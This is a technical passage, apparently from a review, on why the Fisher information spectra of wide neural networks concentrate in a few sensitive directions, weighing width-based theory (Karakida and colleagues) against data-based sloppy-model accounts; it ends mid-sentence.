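Even before training, with random weights and pure noise as input, a network with wide layers and few outputs has a few very sensitive directions and a great many flat ones. Karakida and colleagues derived this in their paper on universal statistics, and it is the main support for the view that width causes the concentration. The flat directions arise mostly because, when every layer has about M units, the number of parameters grows as M² but the squared length of an output's gradient grows only as M. The eigenvalues of F add up to that squared length, averaged over inputs and summed over outputs, so their mean shrinks as 1/M. The large eigenvalues arise because gradients on different inputs point partly in the same direction.

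### The assumptions

The theory covers fully connected networks with L layers of weights and linear outputs. Layer l has α_l M units, where layer 0 is the input. The ratios α_l, the depth L and the number of outputs C stay fixed as M grows, so the input dimension grows in proportion to the hidden widths. Each weight is an independent Gaussian draw with variance σ_w² divided by the number of units in the layer below, and each bias has variance σ_b². Networks usually start training from weights of about this size. Each input coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian draw. The number of parameters P is about αM², with α = α_0α_1 + α_1α_2 + … + α_{L−2}α_{L−1}.

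Almost any common activation function φ works, but the network must be "non-centred", meaning that it has biases or that the average of φ over a standard Gaussian is not zero. Rectified linear units meet the condition without biases because they never output a negative number. Tanh is symmetric around zero, so its average is zero and a tanh network needs biases.

### Order parameters

Let h_j be the activation of unit j in one layer, and let δ_i be the derivative of an output with respect to the pre-activation of unit i in the next layer, which is the weighted sum that the unit feeds into φ. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight between them is δ_i h_j. Lengths and overlaps of gradients therefore depend only on sums of products of activations and sums of products of derivatives. In a wide network, these sums hardly vary from one random draw of the weights to the next. Physicists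 call such summary quantities order parameters, and each layer has four:

| | One input | Two different inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward: average over units of the product of activations | q̂_l | q̂*_l |
| Backward: sum over units of the product of derivatives | q̃_l | q̃*_l |

Let t and t′ be the pre-activations of a unit in layer l on two inputs. Each is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem they are jointly Gaussian. Their variance is σ_w² q̂_{l−1} + σ_b² and their covariance is σ_w² q̂*_{l−1} + σ_b². The recursions are then

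q̂_l = E[φ(t)²] and q̂*_l = E[φ(t)φ(t′)],

q̃_l = σ_w² q̃_{l+1} E[φ′(t)²] and q̃*_l = σ_w² q̃*_{l+1} E[φ′(t)φ′(t′)].

The forward recursion starts at the input with q̂_0 = 1 and q̂*_0 = 0, because two independent noise vectors have almost no overlap. The backward recursion starts at the output with both quantities equal to one. It assumes that the weights used in the backward pass are independent of those used in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. In a follow-up paper, Karakida and colleagues note that Greg Yang has since proved the recursion without this assumption, for activation functions whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial.

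Summing the products δ_i h_j over all the weights gives a squared gradient length of αMκ₁ on one input and an inner product of αMκ₂ between the gradients on two inputs, where

κ₁ = (1/α) Σ_l α_{l−1} q̃_l q̂_{l−1} and κ₂ = (1/α) Σ_l α_{l−1} q̃*_l q̂*_{l−1}.

The derivatives with respect to the biases drop out of both sums in the limit, because there are so few of them.

The linear network solved by hand earlier has L = 2, α = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.1. Its hidden layer has q̂_1 = 1.1 and q̂*_1 = 0.1, and all the backward quantities equal one. This gives the same values as before, κ₁ = 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 and κ₂ = 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. The first layer of weights adds nothing to κ₂ because the inputs do not overlap, so the whole overlap comes from the hidden biases.

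Rectified linear units can produce overlap without biases. With two equally wide hidden layers, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, the activations keep their size from layer to layer, and κ₁ is 1.5. The overlap q̂* rises from 0 at the input to 0.32 and then 0.49, because non-negative activations on two inputs always have a common positive part. This gives κ₂ ≈ 0.34.

### The mean, the maximum and the number of large eigenvalues

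The main results need only κ₁, κ₂ and α. The last two columns of the table compare these results with direct calculation for the linear network, with M = 1,000 and unlimited inputs.

| Statistic of F | Formula for large M | Linear network, formula | Linear network, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean eigenvalue | Cκ₁/M | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| Mean squared eigenvalue | Cα[(N−1)κ₂² + κ₁²]/N | 0.010 | 0.016 |
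| Largest eigenvalue | αM[(N−1)κ₂ + κ₁]/N | 100 | 103 |
| Eigenvalues of at least k, here k = 1 | at most ακ₁CM/k | at most 2,100 | about 1,000 |

The mean of the eigenvalues is of order 1/M, their mean square is of order 1 and their maximum is of order M. The formula for the mean square is the least accurate here because it leaves out the thousand eigenvalues between about 1 and 5. Their squares add up to about 5,000, while the square of the largest eigenvalue is about 10,600. Their share of the total shrinks as the network widens, and at a width of 10,000 the error would be about 6%.

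The proof works with the neural tangent kernel divided by N, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F. With one output, this is an N × N matrix. Up to smaller corrections, every diagonal entry is αMκ₁/N and every other entry is αMκ₂/N. A matrix of this form has only two distinct eigenvalues:

- The vector of all ones has the eigenvalue αM[(N−1)κ₂ + κ₁]/N, which is the sum of a row.
- Every vector whose entries add up to zero has the eigenvalue αM(κ₁ − κ₂)/N.

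With C outputs, the kernel splits into C such blocks, because each output has its own final weights and the entries linking different outputs are smaller by a factor of about √M. The largest eigenvalue therefore occurs C times in the limit. The kernel's diagonal gives the mean eigenvalue, and the sum of all the kernel's squared entries gives the mean squared eigenvalue. The bound on the number of large eigenvalues follows from Markov's inequality. The eigenvalues sum to CαMκ₁, and n eigenvalues of at least k contribute at least nk to that sum, so n cannot exceed CαMκ₁/k.

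We can also find the most sensitive directions from the kernel. Multiplying the vector of all ones by Jᵀ gives the matching eigenvector of F, which is the sum of one output's gradients over all inputs. Karakida, Akaho and Amari proved in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* that the top C eigenvectors are the input-averaged gradients of the C outputs. A step along one of them changes that output by nearly the same amount on every input. In the linear network, the most sensitive direction likewise changed almost only the constant c.

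The formulas imply that, when N is large, the C largest eigenvalues make up a fraction κ₂/κ₁ of the sum, which is about 5% in the linear network and 23% in the rectified one. Most of the total sensitivity is therefore spread thinly over the many other directions. If the threshold k is a fixed fraction ε of the largest eigenvalue, the bound becomes Cκ₁/(εκ₂), which no longer contains M. In the rectified network with one output, at most 437 eigenvalues can exceed 1% of the largest. That limit is the same at a width of 1,000, where there are two million eigenvalues, and at a width of 10,000, where there are 200 million, so nearly all the directions added by widening the network are flat by this relative standard.

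### Simulations and a test on learning rates

Karakida and colleagues checked the formulas on random networks with three layers of weights, one output and 100 Gaussian inputs. They drew 100 networks for each setting, using tanh, rectified linear and linear units over a range of widths. At large widths, the measured mean, mean square and maximum agreed closely with the theory, and the mean agreed even at small widths. The formulas also held at a fixed width as the number of inputs varied.

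The largest eigenvalue can also be tested through training. Near a minimum with zero error, gradient descent with learning rate η and momentum μ changes the distance Δ from the minimum along each eigenvector by the rule

Δ_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ_i + μ)Δ_t − μΔ_{t−1}.

This shrinks to zero only if ηλ_i < 2(1+μ). Training can therefore converge only at learning rates below 2(1+μ)/λ_max, and λ_max grows with width. For the rectified network above, λ_max is about 690 at a width of 1,000, so with μ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.0055. At a width of 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.00055.

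Karakida and colleagues trained networks with four layers of weights and ten outputs over a grid of widths and learning rates. They first used artificial data, with targets from a random "teacher" network of the same kind. Training diverged at learning rates above the predicted limit. Some runs just below the limit also diverged, but the range of learning rates where this happened shrank as the networks got wider. On MNIST digits, with mini-batches of 500 images and one pass through the data, the predicted limit again separated the runs that converged from those that diverged. CIFAR-10 gave almost the same result.

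The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a minimum that looks like a random draw of the weights, so it does not guarantee the agreement on real images. Karakida and colleagues suggest that the weights of wide networks may change so little during training that their starting values remain a good guide. The test is strong evidence for the formula for λ_max but not for any claim about the small eigenvalues, because flat directions never make training diverge.

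### What softmax changes

In a classifier, F contains the extra factor Q, which depends on the predicted probabilities g_k. Karakida and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to M. Their lower bound is the regression value multiplied by the average of g_k(1 − g_k) over inputs, using the class k with the largest average. If ten classes are always equally likely, this multiplier is 0.09, and the true multiplier is 0.1.

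In regression the top C eigenvalues, the outliers, coincide in the limit, but softmax also separates them from one another because Q weights the outputs differently. In random tanh networks with a width of 1,000 and ten outputs, the ten largest eigenvalues formed a long tail beyond the bulk.

Karakida and colleagues conclude that there are C outliers of order M, which matches the usual count of one per class. But their own argument seems to support only C − 1 when the number of inputs grows with the width. A step along the sum of the C averaged gradients raises all C outputs by nearly the same amount, and softmax probabilities do not change when all outputs shift equally. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, used this invariance to predict nine such outliers for a ten-class network trained on CIFAR-10, and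 they found nine. Someone counting outliers on a plot could easily miss the difference between nine and ten.

### Why subtracting the mean output removes the outliers

If the most sensitive directions shift an output equally on all inputs, removing such shifts should remove the outlier eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues subtracted from each output f_k its average over the inputs, E[f_k]. The averaged gradient of the new output is zero, so the top C eigenvectors disappear from F. The remaining spectrum consists mostly of the kernel's other eigenvalue, αM(κ₁ − κ₂)/N.

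The benefit depends on the number of inputs, N. If N stays fixed as M grows, the remaining eigenvalues are still of order M. If N grows in proportion to M, the theory puts the largest remaining eigenvalue somewhere between order 1 and order √M. In simulations with N = M, it stayed roughly constant as the width increased. Consistent with this, rectified networks with the mean subtracted converged at larger learning rates, and the maximum usable learning rate no longer fell with width.

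Batch normalization subtracts the mean over inputs and divides by the standard deviation. In the last layer, subtracting the mean removes the outlier eigenvalues, and the division only changes constants. In the hidden layers, batch normalization does not remove them if the activation function is non-negative, because the last layer of weights still receives activations with a positive mean. Layer normalization also fails to remove them, because it subtracts the mean over a layer's units separately for each input, which leaves the average over inputs in place.

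These experiments are the best evidence for the proposed cause of the outliers, because changing only the mean output removed them while the width stayed the same. Width determines how large the outliers are, but the outliers exist only because outputs on different inputs can change together.

### What rescaling the parameters changes

Work on the neural tangent kernel commonly rescales each weight as σ_w/√M_{l−1} times a parameter with variance one, where M_{l−1} is the number of units in the layer below. A step of length one in the new parameter then changes the weight by much less than one. This reduces the weights' contribution to every eigenvalue by a factor of order M, so the largest eigenvalue of F stops growing with width. The kernel lacks the factor 1/N, so its average eigenvalue stays constant and its largest grows with the number of inputs instead.

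The derivatives with respect to the biases do not shrink as M grows, so after this rescaling they contribute as much as the derivatives with respect to the weights and change both constants. For the linear network, κ₁ rises from 2.1 to 2.3 and κ₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. On 1,000 inputs, the largest eigenvalue rises from about 51 to about 151 times the average of the other non-zero eigenvalues, although the network computes the same function.

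Whether the largest eigenvalue is of order M therefore depends on the units used to measure the weights. However, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean of all P eigenvalues grows as M² in both versions.

### Two cases with an exact spectrum

The mean and maximum eigenvalues leave most of the spectrum undetermined, but the full spectrum can be calculated exactly for some special networks. In *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, Pennington and Worah derived the full distribution of eigenvalues, in the limit of large width, for a network with one hidden layer and equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs. They assumed Gaussian weights, no biases, an activation function that averages to zero, and an F averaged over unlimited Gaussian data. The activation functions in the table are scaled so that their mean square is one.

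| Activation function | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0 (half of all eigenvalues) | 8 |
| Error function | 0.086 | 7.51 |
| Rectified linear, shifted to mean zero | 0.267 | 6.38 |
| Quadratic, chosen to make the eigenvalues as equal as possible | 0.923 | 2.25 |

Half the eigenvalues are zero in the linear case because only the product of the weight matrices matters, and that product has half as many entries as the matrices do. Any nonlinearity raises these eigenvalues above zero. The smallest one equals E[φ²] − (E[φ′])², which is the mean square of the part of φ that no linear function can reproduce.

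These networks are very wide, yet all except the linear network have neither outliers nor a mass of eigenvalues near zero. This is because they are centred, which makes κ₂ zero, and have as many outputs as hidden units. The general formula for the sum of the eigenvalues, CαMκ₁, still holds, but with C = M the sum grows as fast as the number of parameters, so the mean no longer falls with width. The flatness that Karakida and colleagues found therefore depends on having many more hidden units than outputs. Language models are a relevant case because they have thousands of outputs.

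*The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (Hayase and Karakida, 2020) studies deep networks in which all the singular values of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs are close to one. This property, called dynamical isometry, means that a small change in the input nearly keeps its length as it passes through the network. Random orthogonal weights and a nearly linear activation function achieve it approximately. All L layers, including the output layer, again have M units, and F is computed on a single input.

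At most M of the LM² eigenvalues are non-zero. In a wide and deep network of this kind, almost all of the non-zero eigenvalues are close to a single value. Divided by M, that value is about L for inputs of normal size, because each layer preserves the contributions from the layers below and adds about one of its own. The network is therefore flat in almost all directions and about equally sensitive along nearly all the others.

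The predicted limit on the learning rate is 2/L for training on one example at a time. Hayase and Karakida tested it with 500 images each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy collapsed close to this limit. In the deepest networks, some runs slightly above the limit still worked, and in those cases the spectrum had changed a lot during training.

The single-input theory cannot include overlaps between gradients on different inputs, and these overlaps create the outliers in the results of Karakida and colleagues. Simulations with a few inputs agreed with the theory, but with many inputs the largest eigenvalue deviated from the prediction.

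### How universal the statistics are

"Universal" in the title of the original paper refers to how the mean, mean square and maximum scale with M. The same powers of M hold for shallow and deep networks and for a wide class of activation functions, but the constants κ₁ and κ₂ differ between them. The depth must stay fixed as the width grows, because the order parameters can grow exponentially with depth for some choices of σ_w² and σ_b².

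The full spectrum is not universal in this sense. Networks with the same three statistics could have either a bulk with outliers or a sloppy spectrum, so the theory cannot explain why the trained networks in the previous section differed in this way.

*Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (2022) examines the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights. For some activation functions, even the presence of an outlier eigenvalue depends on the kurtosis of the weights and data, which measures how heavy the tails of their distributions are. In one series of examples, the largest eigenvalue stayed within the bulk when the weights were +1 or −1 at random, separated from it when most of the weights were Gaussian, and moved further away when all of them were.

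In *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks*, Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi (2021) studied the Fisher information matrix for the output weights of a random network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. They found that its largest eigenvalues come in clusters. The single top eigenvalue is followed by a cluster whose eigenvectors are combinations of the rows of the first weight matrix, which has one row for each input coordinate. A further cluster involves the products of pairs of rows. Calculations with about 10,000 hidden units approximately confirmed this pattern.

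Steps along directions in the first cluster below the top group add roughly linear functions of the input to the network's output, and steps along those in the next cluster add roughly quadratic ones. With ten input coordinates, the top group and these two clusters contain 1, 10 and 54 directions, however wide the hidden layer is. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the tangent kernel and derives an approximate formula for the functions that such networks represent.

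Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, derived the full bulk distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They point out that when the number of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units, the hidden weights shift all the eigenvalues by the same amount. In the larger regime, the hidden weights affect the shape of the bulk, which depends on the activation function, the distribution of the output weights and the ratios of the dimensions. Their result assumes unstructured random data and does not cover outliers.

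### Flat directions that come only from small samples

One objection is that much of this flatness comes from the small sample rather than from width itself, because the rank bound makes nearly all eigenvalues zero when there are few inputs. This objection applies to the simulations of Karakida and colleagues. At a width of 1,000, their networks had about two million parameters, but with one output and 100 inputs, at most 100 eigenvalues could be non-zero. The rank bound alone therefore makes more than 99.99% of the directions flat. Agreement on the mean eigenvalue confirms the formula for the total sensitivity, but it isn't evidence of flatness beyond what the sample size imposes.

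The theorems do not depend on a small sample, since the formula for the mean does not contain N and the bound of ακ₁CM/k holds for any number of inputs. For the rectified network at a width of 1,000, this bound allows at most 3,000 eigenvalues of 1 or more. The rank bound is stricter below 3,000 inputs, so the width result adds something new only above that number. Even there, the theorems limit only how many eigenvalues are large, and the rest need not be exactly zero.

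More recent results also count against explaining the concentration by the number of samples alone. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, Arjevani (2026) studied small networks with rectified linear units, trained to separate clouds of points. The mass of Hessian eigenvalues near zero remained when the samples far outnumbered the parameters. It also remained for the expected loss, where the rank bound does not apply. Arjevani also proved that at random initialization the share of eigenvalues near zero tends to one as the network widens. This supports the link with width, although the result concerns the Hessian rather than the Fisher information, and Arjevani attributes the effect to symmetry.

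*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports the spectrum of F, computed on increasing numbers of images, for a larger network that classified its CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. The distribution of eigenvalues stabilized as the sample grew, especially among the small eigenvalues, so these are unlikely to be an artifact of the sample size. Even with the largest sample, the calculation cannot measure more directions than the rank bound allows.

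### Trained networks and other architectures

The argument for applying the theory after training is that when M is large enough and the parameters have the usual scaling, the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, so the statistics at the start remain valid throughout. The regression matrix in the earlier experiment with networks of width 2,000 behaved this way. The argument does not cover narrower networks or those whose internal features change substantially.

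Kühn and Rosenow tested the mechanism directly. They first took a random network with rectified linear units, 20 inputs and three outputs, and used its own outputs as targets so that its Hessian equalled F. The network had three large eigenvalues, one per output, that a linear network with the same weights lacked, and these came from the averaged gradients. They also tested a harder case, a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 128 units, about 411,000 parameters, no biases and a test accuracy of 53%. Its nine outliers fit the same mechanism, even though the network was trained and much narrower than the theory requires.

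There is less evidence for other architectures. Karakida and colleagues expected their method to extend to convolutional and residual networks, for which similar recursions already exist, but they did not do the calculation. Arjevani sketches results for convolutional networks, graph networks and transformers that rely on symmetry rather than large width.

Width explains less of the spectrum below the outliers. The CIFAR-10 network of Kühn and Rosenow had about 900 directions of high curvature in addition to its nine outliers. They had rescaled the images so that 100 input directions carried most of the variation, and softmax responds to nine output differences, which gives a product of 900. The width of the hidden layers does not affect this product.

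## The view that concentration comes from the data

In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network, the number of high-curvature directions depended on how many input directions carried most of the variation between images. According to a second account of the concentration, which generalizes this observation, a network's data vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most. The Fisher matrix has the same pattern as a result, so the network is much more sensitive along some parameter directions than others. The idea grew out of work on scientific models with far fewer parameters than a neural network.

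### Good predictions from unknown parameters

*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of how cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. The eigenvalues of its Hessian span more than a factor of a million, so the model's behaviour is over a thousand times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others.

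A fit to such data leaves most individual parameters very uncertain, but the predictions can still be precise. The parameter sets that fit the data differ mainly along flat directions, where an error in one parameter compensates for an error in another, so they predict nearly the same behaviour. Errors from measuring each parameter separately do not compensate for one another. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that separate measurements usually constrain predictions less well than fitting all the parameters together, unless the measurements are very precise.

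The standard small example is a sum of decaying exponentials, y(t) = Σ exp(−θ_μt), with unknown decay rates θ_μ. Lowering one rate has almost the same effect on the sum as lowering another, so many different sets of rates fit the same curve. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) note that a prediction is reliable as long as it depends on the same sensitive parameter combinations as the data. They cite seventeen systems biology models with sloppy spectra, along with examples from other fields, including accelerator design and insect flight.

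Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, distinguish sloppiness from two more familiar problems. Exact redundancy between parameters gives eigenvalues of zero, whereas those of a sloppy model are small but positive. Sloppiness is also not mainly due to a mixture of fast and slow processes, because a biological network model stays sloppy when all its rate constants are set to one. A sloppy model can have well-determined parameters. For example, the standard model of the cosmic microwave background is sloppy, but the measurements are precise enough to determine every parameter.

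The eigenvalues change with the units of the parameters, just as they change when the weights of wide networks are rescaled. Sethna, Transtrum and their co-workers therefore also measure the set of possible predictions. Each setting of the parameters gives a list of predictions, which is a point in a space with one dimension per prediction. Together these points form a surface called the model manifold. Its width in a given direction is the length of the shortest path within the surface from one edge to the other, which does not depend on the parameters' units.

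In the models measured, each width of the surface was smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Such a surface is called a hyper-ribbon. An ordinary ribbon has a large length, a much smaller width and a tiny thickness, and a hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many more dimensions. When the parameters are logarithms of rates, the width in each direction is close to the square root of the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue.

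### Why a smooth function has few sensitive directions

*Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009) explains hyper-ribbons by comparing models to interpolation. Once a few points on a smooth curve are fixed, the rest of the curve can hardly move, however the remaining parameters vary. The explanation does not apply to models whose data measure each parameter individually, or to models that depend chaotically on their parameters.

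Quinn and colleagues make the argument precise with a Taylor series. Suppose the input is a single number x between −R and R, with R below one, and the model's output is a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, where the coefficients depend on the parameters but never exceed one in size. Dropping everything after the first k terms changes the output by at most

Rᵏ + Rᵏ⁺¹ + … = Rᵏ/(1 − R).

Every curve the model can produce is therefore within this distance of a polynomial with k coefficients, even if the model has a million parameters.

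The same step bounds the Fisher eigenvalues. Each column of the Jacobian J holds the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter, evaluated at the N inputs, and this derivative is also a function of x. Suppose its Taylor coefficients do not exceed one either. Cutting every column after k terms leaves a matrix of rank at most k and changes each of the NP entries by at most Rᵏ/(1 − R). The (k+1)-th singular value of J cannot be larger than the total size of this change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since F = JᵀJ/N,

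λ_{k+1} ≤ P R²ᵏ/(1 − R)².

With R = 0.5, the bound falls by a factor of four from each eigenvalue to the next. For a model with a million parameters, at most 21 eigenvalues can exceed one millionth.

A polynomial with five coefficients shows the effect in numbers. If the coefficients are the parameters, the Jacobian has the entries x_jᵏ. This is a Vandermonde matrix, and *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) traces sloppy spectra to its singular values. For the inputs −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, they are:

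| Direction | Singular value of J | Eigenvalue of F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.00067 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.000023 |

If the vector of coefficients can have any length up to one, the predictions fill an ellipsoid about 210 times as long as it is thick. The flat directions here arise because powers such as x² and x⁴ have similar shapes on this interval, so a rise in one coefficient can largely cancel a fall in another. They do not come from uneven data, since the inputs are evenly spaced.

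*Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) derives bounds of this kind for whole classes of smooth models. Quinn and colleagues illustrate them with models of exponential decay, enzyme reaction speed and the number of infected people in an epidemic. The manifolds of all three models fit inside the same thin ellipsoid.

### From smooth functions to uneven data

Smoothness is a much weaker constraint when there are many inputs. A quadratic polynomial in one variable has three coefficients, but one in 3,072 variables, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, has about 4.7 million. Cutting the Taylor series after the quadratic terms would therefore still allow about 4.7 million sensitive directions. Smoothness can explain the flatness of an image classifier only if the images vary mainly along far fewer than 3,072 directions.

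Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) give another reason to look for explanations other than smoothness in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so the full set of predictions they could make is not a thin ribbon. They argue that if trained networks still stay within a small part of that set, the task must be the cause.

Linear regression shows the data's effect on the spectrum most directly. For f(x) = w·x, the gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so F is the input correlation matrix E[xxᵀ]. Gutenkunst and colleagues used plane fitting as their example of a problem that is not sloppy, with eigenvalues of roughly equal size. That holds when the inputs vary about equally in all directions, but the same model has an uneven spectrum when they don't.

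The linear network solved by hand earlier behaves almost as simply. Without its biases, F = AᵀE[xxᵀ]A, and the eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie between about 1 and 5, so the i-th largest eigenvalue of F is between about one and five times the i-th largest eigenvalue of the data's correlation matrix. If the data's eigenvalues are spread evenly over nine orders of magnitude, so are the thousand non-zero eigenvalues of F. The other million eigenvalues are exactly zero for any data, so they cannot come from the data.

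### The spectra of images and of trained networks

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same correspondence in nonlinear networks. They found that in typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply at first, and the many small eigenvalues that follow are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very wide range.

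One study, included in Mao's (2025) dissertation *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, trained a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and computed roughly the 3,000 largest eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix and Hessian without approximation. Both spectra had the same general shape as the spectrum of the images. The dissertation reports the same shape for the activations of each layer, the gradients with respect to those activations, and the Jacobian of each output. The shape was already present at initialization, so training did not create it. Other convolutional and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 or MNIST gave similar results, but networks trained on artificial inputs whose spectrum lacked this shape did not show the pattern.

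The comparison is mostly by eye. Mao rescaled the spectra to start from the same largest value, so the plots show only their shapes, and only for the top of the spectrum. For a fully connected MNIST network with about 0.8 million parameters, Mao fitted a line to the logarithms of the smaller Hessian eigenvalues, using the K-FAC approximation. At the fitted slope of 0.0004, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of ten about every 5,800 places. If this continued through all 0.8 million, they would span some 140 orders of magnitude, far more than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve. "Evenly spread" can therefore describe only the upper part of this spectrum.

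There is also reason to expect that a network's eigenvalues won't be spaced as evenly as those of its data, even if their wide range comes from the data. In the K-FAC approximation, each eigenvalue of a layer's block is the product of an activation eigenvalue and a gradient eigenvalue. If both sets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their products are not. Starting from the largest, successive factors of ten contain products in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7, until one of the two sets runs out.

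### What the trace bound proves

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the trace of F, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. It applies to a classifier with C classes, L hidden layers and no biases, whose activation function is zero at zero and has a slope of at most a:

tr F ≤ 2C a²ᴸ · tr E[xxᵀ] · Σ_k Π_{j≠k} ‖W_j‖²

Here ‖W_j‖ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer j can stretch a vector. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the sensitivity of the network's outputs to that layer's output. The layers below limit the size of the activations and the layers above limit the sensitivity, so each term of the sum leaves out the layer whose gradient it bounds. The same bound holds for the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian.

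The bound limits the network's total sensitivity, and therefore the number of eigenvalues above any fixed size, but it does not determine the shape of the spectrum. If a thousand eigenvalues sum to 1,000, they could all equal 1, or a single eigenvalue could equal 1,000 and the rest 0.

The data factor in the bound does not measure shape either. The trace of E[xxᵀ] is the average squared length of an input, which is the same for images that vary along ten directions as for random noise of the same overall size. Yang and colleagues kept this trace roughly constant across their artificial datasets while changing how fast the eigenvalues decayed, so this factor cannot explain differences between those datasets.

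The bound is also loose. For the linear network without biases, it gives 10,000, while the true trace is about 2,000. The gap grows with depth. At the usual starting weights for rectified linear units, the squared stretch ‖W_j‖² of a square layer is about 8, so each additional layer makes the bound about eight times larger, even though the layer and its activation function together leave the squared size of a typical vector unchanged.

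A second theorem concerns the shape of the spectrum. For one output and the weights of one layer, let h be the activations entering the layer, and let g be the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's pre-activations. The layer's block of JᵀJ is then the average of ggᵀ ⊗ hhᵀ, where ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Replacing ggᵀ with the identity matrix times the largest possible value of |g|² cannot lower any eigenvalue. The sorted eigenvalues of the block are therefore at most that value times the sorted eigenvalues of E[hhᵀ], each repeated once per pre-activation in the layer.

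In the first layer, h is the input, so this theorem ties the spectrum directly to the data. In later layers, it requires the activations to have a decaying spectrum. Mao observed this decay in the trained networks but calls it "rather difficult to prove in general". Mao does show, for one case, that the eigenvalues of the activations must fall faster than 1/i in an infinitely wide layer with bounded weights. A 1/i decay is far slower than the geometric decay of a sloppy spectrum.

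Even in the first layer, the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the true eigenvalues could fall much faster than the data's. The limit also repeats each data eigenvalue once for every unit in the next layer, so with 50 large data eigenvalues and 600 units, the theorem allows 30,000 large eigenvalues in the block. The theorem does not cover the entries between layers, which dominated the Hessian in the tests of Granziol and Juarev. The case that F mirrors the data in deep networks therefore depends much more on the measured spectra than on these theorems. The same group uses the decay of the Hessian to count effective parameters in a PAC-Bayes bound on test error.

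### Many architectures along one path

Further evidence comes from networks' predictions during training. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, optimizer, batch size, regularization and random initialization. The architectures included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and a vision transformer. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

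Each set of predictions assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. Each group of ten adds up to one, so the whole set is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues computed a distance between every two points, based on how much the predicted distributions overlap, and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserves these distances. The method resembles principal component analysis, but some coordinates subtract from the squared distance.

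Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the pairwise distances, and fifty captured 98%. In the 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues report 71% for two dimensions and 98% for fifty, and give network sizes of 0.6 to 50 million weights, whereas the 2023 paper lists 0.3 to 43.9 million. On test images, three dimensions captured 63% and fifty captured 95%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet gave 84% and 96%.

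These percentages depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues of the distance matrix. The measure is one minus the square root of the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that the map leaves out, so a value of 71% means the map leaves out about 8% of that sum. The remaining dimensions could contain much finer structure without noticeably changing the result.

Larger residual networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones but moved along it faster. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the choice of optimizer. Even linear classifiers, which cannot fit the data perfectly, traced out a similar set of predictions, so the shared path is unlikely to depend on a special feature of deep networks.

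The paths' shared endpoints may also contribute to the concentration. Nearly all the networks start by giving every class about the same probability, and most end close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues built another map from four points: the starting point, the correct labels and two averages of partly trained networks. For one convolutional architecture, this map preserved the distances about as well as the original. When networks started close together, the paths were also low-dimensional on artificial inputs without any decay. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to both the structure of typical datasets and the common starting point.

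A low-dimensional set of predictions does not imply a low-dimensional set of weights. Mao and colleagues found that a few principal components could not describe the weights of runs from different initializations. The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the predictions are to small parameter changes in any direction, including the many directions that training never takes.

### The linear theory and its three controls

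The 2025 paper explains the low-dimensional paths for linear regression, where the calculation is exact. The model is f(x) = w·x, with more input coordinates than examples. Let r_t be the vector of residuals on the N examples after t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. Then

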